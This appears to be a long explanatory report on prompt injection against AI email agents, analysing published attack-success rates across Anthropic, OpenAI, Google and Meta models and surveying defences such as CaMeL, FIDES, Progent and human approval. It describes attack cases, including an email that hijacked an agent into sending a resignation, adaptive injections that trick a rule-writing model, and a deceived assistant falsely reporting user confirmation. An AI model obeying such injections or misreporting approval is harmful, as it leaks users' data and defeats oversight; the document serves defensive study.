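The attack rates that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 have circulated widely without a clear account of what they measure. Willison (2025) transcribed them in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* from the announcement's chart of "prompt-injection style attacks". Attackers succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%.

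The data came from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, built by the security company Gray Swan. Thousands of expert testers wrote attacks on agents, and Gray Swan kept a set that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* described the figures as the rate at which very strong injections break through the model's safeguards. That description is doubtful, because Anthropic mentions added safeguards for Opus 4.5 only in its browser and graphical-interface tests.

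A bigger problem is that Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5, one covering indirect injection alone and the other adding direct injection and jailbreaks. The 63.0% almost certainly belongs to the combined chart, because in February 2026 Anthropic put Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts on indirect attacks alone. Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, but those are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, also mentions the 4.7% just after saying that direct attacks still often worked.

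A stranger who writes to the mailbox assistant can use only indirect injection, so 16.5% is the more relevant figure. That rate is still high for an assistant that receives 100 injections every ten days.

### Why repeated attempts add up more slowly than expected

Suppose each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then

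$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The table compares this formula with the published figures for Opus 4.5. The last column gives the value of $p$ that would produce each measured figure if the formula were right.

| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% | Measured | Value of $p$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 1.0% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but far too high at one hundred, because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. In a hypothetical benchmark where attacks succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 5%. From that average, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in one hundred. The true figures are 33%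 and 50%, and more attempts would not raise the 50% because attacks never succeed in the other half of the scenarios.

Attempts can depend on each other in the opposite way if the attacker learns from them. ART uses attacks that people have already written, so its attacks don't improve from one attempt to the next. In one test by Deep and colleagues, the attacker needed more than 200 rounds to get the secrets, so a forecast based on the success rate in the early rounds would have been far too optimistic.

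An operator might apply the formula to the mailbox assistant using Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the lowest on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. With 300 injections a month, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. That estimate is too high for ordinary criminal mail, because most of those emails would be cruder than the benchmark's attacks, but it could be much too low for an attacker who has rented the same model and practised on it.

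The benchmark rate is also an average over many scenarios, while the mailbox assistant is a single deployment. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with reasoning on. The test covered 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, and every success came from the same scenario, so the rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. If the mailbox assistant faced ten equally skilled attacks a day, the average would suggest a 5% chance of at least one success each day. The chance would be 54% if the assistant resembled the weak scenario, and close to zero if it resembled the others. Its operator can't tell which it resembles without testing it against attacks.

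### Perfect scores that depended on the attacker

VentureBeat pointed out that the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 differed sharply between two environments. In coding, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the model reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts broke 78.6% of the scenarios. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%, but there were only 14 scenarios, so the number broken fell from 11 to 8.

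Both tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that searches for attacks and improves with practice, but the version for graphical interfaces was stronger, so the results don't show that the model was safe with code and unsafe with a screen. Anthropic had asked for the stronger version because Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, had resisted every attack from the previous one. Against the stronger version, the same model with the same setting failed in 78.6% of scenarios, so its earlier perfect score was mostly due to the weakness of the attacker.

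The same thing happened with the coding test three months later. Shade could not find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a new version against Opus 4.6 and older models. With reasoning on, the new version succeeded within 200 attempts in 60.0% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 57.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no result for Opus 4.6 against this attacker and warns readers not to compare the new figures with earlier ones. Another model, Mythos Preview, still had an attack success rate of 0.0% with reasoning on.

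In browser use, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on Anthropic's earlier automated test. Anthropic then hired professional testers, who found new attacks in more complex web environments, and 31.5% of those attacks worked on the same model.

A newer model can also be easier to attack than an older one. In the coding test, single attempts succeeded 2.34% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8. In the browser test, the rate was 5.9% for Mythos Preview and 29.7% for the later Mythos 5, again with reasoning on. An operator who lets the mailbox assistant move automatically to each new version may therefore get one that is easier to attack.

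### What the safeguards do and who gets them

The safeguards that cut Opus 4.8's browser attack rate from 31.5% to 0.5% are mainly probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds another model-side check, a classifier that blocks tool calls it labels as dangerous.

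The table shows results for Opus 4.8 with reasoning on. The "scenarios" columns give the share in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts: no safeguards | Attempts: safeguards | Scenarios: no safeguards | Scenarios: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 10 attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

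In coding, the safeguards stopped 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they reduced the number of broken scenarios by only about a third, from 23 of 40 to 15. An attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed, so a safeguard that stops most attempts can still leave most of the vulnerable scenarios exploitable. On the graphical interface, the number of broken scenarios rose by one. Anthropic explains that one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which is well within chance. The safeguards therefore appear to have made no measurable difference there to an attacker with 200 attempts.

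The safeguards worked far better in the browser than in coding. The mailbox assistant resembles a coding agent as much as a browser agent, so it is unsafe to assume that the browser figure applies to it.

Anthropic doesn't give a false positive rate with these attack rates, though that rate matters nearly as much for an assistant that reads 99,990 clean emails a day. It does say that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance between robustness and false positives than Opus 4.7, which was more resistant to attacks in the coding test.

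The operator may not get the probes. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, while customers who use the model through its API, the interface for other companies' software, don't get these safeguards. Anthropic's own description is consistent with this, as it refers throughout to protections in its products. An organisation that builds its mailbox assistant on the API should therefore start from the rates without safeguards, unless Anthropic confirms in writing that the probes apply. The organisation can't build its own probes without access to the model's internals. It could add a detector that reads the emails instead, but would have to measure that detector separately.

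### Comparing one developer with another

Few published figures allow a fair comparison between developers. The best available come from Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Anthropic adopted it in place of ART because Anthropic's models had come close to a perfect score on ART. Gray Swan built the newer benchmark with Anthropic, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that could lead to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unintended payment. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which Anthropic reported in July 2026. All the models had reasoning turned on.

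| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, but it tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. In that respect, the set-up did not favour Claude. The margin between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also large, since attackers succeeded more often with one attempt at Sol than with fifteen at Opus 5. Anthropic ran the same test on Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that the result is not directly comparable, because the competition's participants had attacked that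 model themselves and some of the attacks were made to fit it.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red, resisted every recorded human attack from a 2025 competition. Against Gray Swan's newer collection of attacks, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. This result is consistent with OpenAI's claim of a large improvement over GPT-5.1, since GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red. But it suggests that the latest round of training added little protection against attacks that people had devised independently, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues thought possible.

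OpenAI's score for connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The drop is small, but if the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI did not present this as a regression. The attacks were already known, so the scores don't measure how either model would do against new ones.

Google disclosed less. VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection in its launch material for Gemini 3 but gave no figure, and that Google's separate safety report did not list prompt injection among the areas its testers attacked. The 92.0% rate for Gemini 3 Pro after 100 ART attempts comes from Anthropic's announcement and probably includes direct injections and jailbreaks. Meta's rate of 1.75% on AgentDojo measures its LlamaFirewall detectors on recorded runs of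 other models, so it can't be used as the missing rate for a Meta model.

All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, and none can replace a test of either model. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to treat a model as untested in any environment for which its developer has published no rate. Buyers should also ask for the rate with and without safeguards, the number of attempts, and a description of the attacker.

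### Has Opus 5 solved prompt injection in browsers?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the boldest reading of the July results. It relies on a single finding that, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts. The article says that this holds only with auto mode and that the attack success rate is 3.7% without it.

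The headline overstates what the test shows about Opus 5. With auto mode on, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures, and Opus 4.8 had one. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios. If auto mode could reduce that number to zero, the test cannot show that Opus 5 itself was the decisive part of the defence.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that Opus 5 is "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is true on the Gray Swan benchmark and the graphical-interface test, but Sonnet 5 did better in the coding and browser tests without safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 is the most robust of its Opus models.

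Zero failures in 129 scenarios still leaves some statistical uncertainty. Suppose auto mode fails in a share $q$ of all scenarios of this kind, and the 129 are a random sample of them. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^{129}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The true rate could be as high as one scenario in 43. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so it would be a mistake to calculate the bound from all 1,290 attempts, which would give 0.23%.

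The mailbox assistant needs a much lower rate than that. For a 95% chance that none of a month's 300 independent injections succeeds, the success rate can be no higher than about one in 5,800. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 17,500 independent attacks without a success.

Even a sample of that size would only cover attacks like the ones in it, because the formula assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones, and an attacker can use others. In May, Anthropic said that the professional testers had developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and that it had then tried them on other models. The July figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical to those from May, which suggests that Anthropic reused the same attacks on Opus 5. If so, the zero shows that auto mode stops strong attacks written for an older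 model, but not what would happen if the testers spent a few weeks learning how auto mode works and revising their attacks.

The result is still strong evidence of progress against known attacks, because the same collection succeeded in 62.8% of the scenarios on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. An operator whose attackers reuse published techniques would therefore gain a lot from auto mode. But Opus 4.5 also had a perfect score on graphical interfaces until a stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

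A live competition would test the claim better. In May, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts won prizes for attacking Opus 4.8 and other models in 12 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. The Claude models ran without their product safeguards, so the contest did not test how well those safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5. To test The Decoder's claim, that contest would have to leave auto mode on and tell the participants how auto mode works.

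## Restricting what a deceived model can do

Even a perfect result in that contest would not rule out attacks nobody tried, so the operator of the mailbox assistant should plan for the model to be deceived. OpenAI does the same for its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, the company's December 2025 post about the agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company's automated attacker had recently written an email that hijacked the agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

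OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) likens the strongest attacks to social engineering, in which someone manipulates a person into doing harm. In tests with one particular user request, an attack email written as a routine follow-up about a restructuring worked on ChatGPT half the time. OpenAI says that detectors usually miss attacks this well developed, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends giving an agent the limits that a person in the same job would have. For example, a company that lets support staff issue refunds expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds.

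A model may need tighter limits than a person, because an email that deceives one copy of it will probably deceive the others.

### Two rules for combining capabilities

The mailbox assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who assemble their own assistants to avoid the combination entirely. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data left by, but they can't do this when a customer connects tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that could read issues filed by strangers, access private code and publish changes.

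Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, since it includes deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example through human approval.

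Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email bot very like the mailbox assistant. The operator can restrict any one of the three properties.

| Property restricted | How the email bot changes | What the mailbox assistant would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders | Summaries of strangers' mail |
| Private data | It runs without access to real data, for example in a test environment | Answers from old mail |
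| Communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

The last option suits the mailbox assistant best, because reading strangers' mail is its main job. Restricting the senders would also fail to stop an attacker who had taken over a trusted sender's account.

An agent may switch properties during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web and then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The operator also has to watch what passes between sessions. If the assistant summarises a hostile email in one session and the summary goes into the next, the second session contains untrusted content too.

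Both rules apply to the agent as a whole, so they can't be used to distinguish a harmless reply from one that contains the archive. Software has to examine individual actions to do that.

### Checking each action outside the model

In security engineering, a reference monitor is software that checks every action against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues give the three classic requirements: nothing can bypass the monitor, an attacker can't tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Passwords and access rights alone don't do this job. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The mailbox assistant has permission to search the archive and send mail, but a particular search may have nothing to do with what the user asked for.

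Under Biba integrity, a rule from the 1970s, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer authorise sensitive actions. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the mailbox assistant from sending anything after it had opened a stranger's email. Newer designs avoid this by keeping the email away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

### CaMeL on one email task

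CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, uses two models. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it extends his 2023 two-model proposal.

Suppose a member of staff asks the mailbox assistant to send the March invoice to the address in the latest email from Hallam, a supplier. A planning model receives this request, but no emails, and writes a short program:

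```
message = latest_email(sender="Hallam")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the invoice go?", message, returns=EmailAddress)
invoice = find_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The system then carries out the program as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores Hallam's email. The planning model never receives it.
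2. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email to find the address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. If the email contains an instruction to search the archive, the quarantined model has no means of obeying. The worst it can do is return the attacker's address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two kinds, one recording where a value came from and the other recording who may read it. The address gets an untrusted label because it came from an outside email, and the invoice gets a list of permitted readers.
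4. Before the last line runs, a policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. If the address is on a list of trusted recipients, the invoice goes out. If not, the software can refuse or ask the user.

The final check fixes a weakness in Willison's original proposal. In that design, an injection could not change the plan, but it could change the address that the quarantined model extracted, so the document would go to the attacker.

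CaMeL never has to recognise an injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. An email can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

### What the guarantee costs

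With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues and *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) report these percentages. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. That is a moderate sacrifice for protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

AgentDojo, however, suits a system that plans in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The paper introduces 60 tasks that all require this, each containing a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Undefended agents built on four models completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks, but with CaMeL none of the four completed any.

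CaMeL's score of zero is unsurprising because every task violates the assumption behind it, and some of the researchers had developed a competing defence, DRIFT. But staff do make requests like these. For example, CaMeL can't turn "Sort out whatever Hallam needs" into a program until something has read Hallam's email.

Two other tests also found that CaMeL makes agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) rated CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but found that it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models. Some of this team had also built rival systems. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly generated cases, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, which has a model find and remove injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed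 90% of tasks. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only about 40 cases, which would mean the two defences differed by just two successful attacks. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be explained by a small sample.

### Labels in FIDES and rules in Progent

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks labels through an agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the usual scheme, in which each value is either trusted or untrusted and either public or secret. If software computes a value $c$ from $a$ and $b$, its label is

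$$\text{label}(c) = \text{label}(a) \sqcup \text{label}(b)$$

where $\sqcup$ takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so untrusted overrides trusted and secret overrides public. A reply based on a stranger's email and an old contract is therefore both untrusted and secret, and a policy can stop it from leaving the organisation. Like CaMeL, FIDES can hide untrusted text from the planning model. Its developers report that it handles a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss of usefulness.

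Progent is simpler and applies rules to each tool call. For example, a rule might let the agent send email only to addresses within the organisation. An operator can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, Progent checks only the tool's name and arguments, not where the arguments came from, so a rule that allows email to any colleague still allows it when an injected instruction chose the recipient.

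A model can write Progent's rules for each request. *Progent* (2025) includes prompts that ask a model whether the result of a tool call requires new permissions, and then have it update them. This makes the rules more flexible, but an attacker can try to deceive the model that sets them.

### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model with an injection that presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. They hoped the model would add the attacker's tool to the permitted list. The table shows the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, averaged over three runs.

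| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It used a single handwritten template and did worse on Slack than the standard attack, probably because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Nobody tried an optimised attack or one that needed only permitted tools. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules, and the test covered only eight user tasks in each setting.

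The workspace most resembles the mailbox assistant, but it provides no evidence about Progent because no attack worked there even without a defence. The small model answered the user's questions about calendars and emails and ignored the injections.

Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and employees of a company developing tools based on the same approach wrote it.

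Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a language model that revised each injection over six rounds with only the injection's success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o mini, 52.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. With DRIFT, which combines fixed constraints with a model that looks for conflicting instructions, the success rate rose from 2.6% for fixed attacks to 6.4% for revised ones. These results support the case for enforcement outside the model, though six rounds is far fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

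### What these systems leave open

None of these systems prevents an attacker from making the model write a false summary, because writing a summary involves no forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its goals.

Attackers can also abuse actions that the policy permits. If the mailbox assistant may answer a supplier, an injection could make it confirm false bank details in an ordinary reply. The problem is worst when the user delegates the decision, for example by asking the assistant to add any meeting request to the calendar. A policy that stopped outsiders' emails from triggering actions would make that feature useless. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the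 action.

Labels are only as reliable as the software that assigns them. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, CaMeL will treat it as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled values as trusted, whereas a fail-safe default would treat them as untrusted.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database containing an injection, and a second included a summary in a request to the third. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the attacker. Across a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it separately. The rate was 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel that preserved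 the labels.

A program's decisions can reveal private data even if the program never sends the data itself. Suppose a plan sends "yes" to a supplier if a secret budget exceeds a million and "no" otherwise. Neither word inherits the budget file's label, because neither came from the file, but the supplier still learns something about the budget. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels are insufficient for some plans if they follow only the data and not such decisions. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this kind of leak. The paper also finds that an attacker can learn private information from a refused tool call if the error message includes the call's arguments, so the message should name only the tool.

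*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policy rules by hand, but that a model updating the rules may relax them after reading a hostile tool result. The operator of the mailbox assistant should therefore write the basic limits by hand and allow a model only to tighten them.

### Asking a person to approve

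When software can't determine whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user. CaMeL can ask before sending to an unknown address, and Meta suggests approval for agents that have all three risky properties. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

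People who face many such requests may start approving them out of habit. CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. But neither Meta nor Willison gives a measured rate of how often people approve requests out of habit.

The mailbox assistant would encourage the habit. Suppose 200 staff are each asked to approve five replies per working day, 1,000 in total, and one hijacked reply a week reaches them. Only one request in 5,000 is then malicious, and each person will see one about every four years. Because almost every request they see is harmless, they will learn that clicking "approve" is safe.

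A cautious designer can assume that the person approves every request. Progent used a simulated user who did so in some of its own adaptive tests, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. To measure how carefully real staff check requests, the operator can insert harmless test requests with an obviously wrong recipient and count how many people approve them. Repeating the test after a few months would show whether attention has declined.

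The software must also collect the user's approval itself. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector that sends a message only if the assistant reports that the user has confirmed it. Considus, which makes the connector, admits that a deceived assistant could report this falsely and calls the step "a speed bump and not a wall". A confirmation button outside the assistant's control would prevent false reports. The software should display the actual recipient, text and attachments next to the button, because a description written by the assistant could be part of the attack.

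### Rebuilding the mailbox assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The operator can apply the same idea by splitting the mailbox assistant into three programs that each have only the tools they need and start every task with a fresh input.

| Program | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
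|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One new email | Only that email | None |
| Questions | Outside emails in the archive | All mail that the user may read | None |
| Replies | One conversation | Only messages the recipient has already received or sent | Replies within that conversation |

A model can decide which program should handle a request, as long as it reads only the user's words. Letting the model choose makes the assistant more convenient, but the separation doesn't depend on that choice.

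The summary program can't search or send. Software strips invisible text from the email and displays the summary as plain text, with no images or clickable links. A deceived model can therefore only write a bad summary, and model-side checks add the most against this remaining risk. A model trained to ignore embedded instructions will write fewer false summaries, a detector can withhold some suspicious emails, and a second model can compare the summary with the original. These checks will still miss some attacks, so staff should take a supplier's bank details from the organisation's records and never from a summary.

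For questions about old mail, the program can search anything the user is allowed to read. It doesn't need CaMeL's fixed plan because it can't send data out, provided that its answers are plain text and the search tool doesn't contact outside services. If an injection makes it run an extra search, the results go only to the user, who could already read them. A detector can make wrong answers less likely by removing planted emails from the search results before the model reads them.

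Replies need stricter rules. Considus accepts an address as a recipient only if it has appeared in a sender or recipient field of an email. This stops an instruction to forward invoices to an address that appears only in the text of a message. However, the rule still allows a hostile sender's own address, which is in the sender field, and the address of any accomplice the sender copies in.

The operator therefore has to restrict the contents of a reply as well as its recipients. The reply program should receive only the messages in the conversation that every recipient has already seen. It can't attach an old contract because it has no access to the archive. An injection might still make it write a damaging sentence, such as a promise to pay, so it should save replies as drafts by default. A model acting as judge can compare the draft with the user's request and flag promises, payment details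 or anything the user didn't ask for. The judge should be able to hold a draft back, but its approval should never be enough to send one.

When staff need to send archived material to an outsider, they should choose the documents and the recipient themselves, and ordinary software should display both before sending. These cases should be rare enough for people to read what they approve. A model can flag a document that looks confidential or an unusual recipient, but staff should not treat the absence of a warning as permission to send.

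Software can also cap how many replies the model sends to outsiders each hour. The cap won't prevent the first bad reply, but it limits how many more go out before someone notices. A detector's alerts can help people notice sooner.

To test the new design, the operator can replace the model with a script that obeys every injected instruction. If the script can leak private mail, the rules are inadequate, however well the real model resists attacks. The test should cover links, images, error messages and messages to the user's own mailbox as well as ordinary replies. The operator should repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or a trusted address, since EchoLeak sent data out through a site on an approved list.
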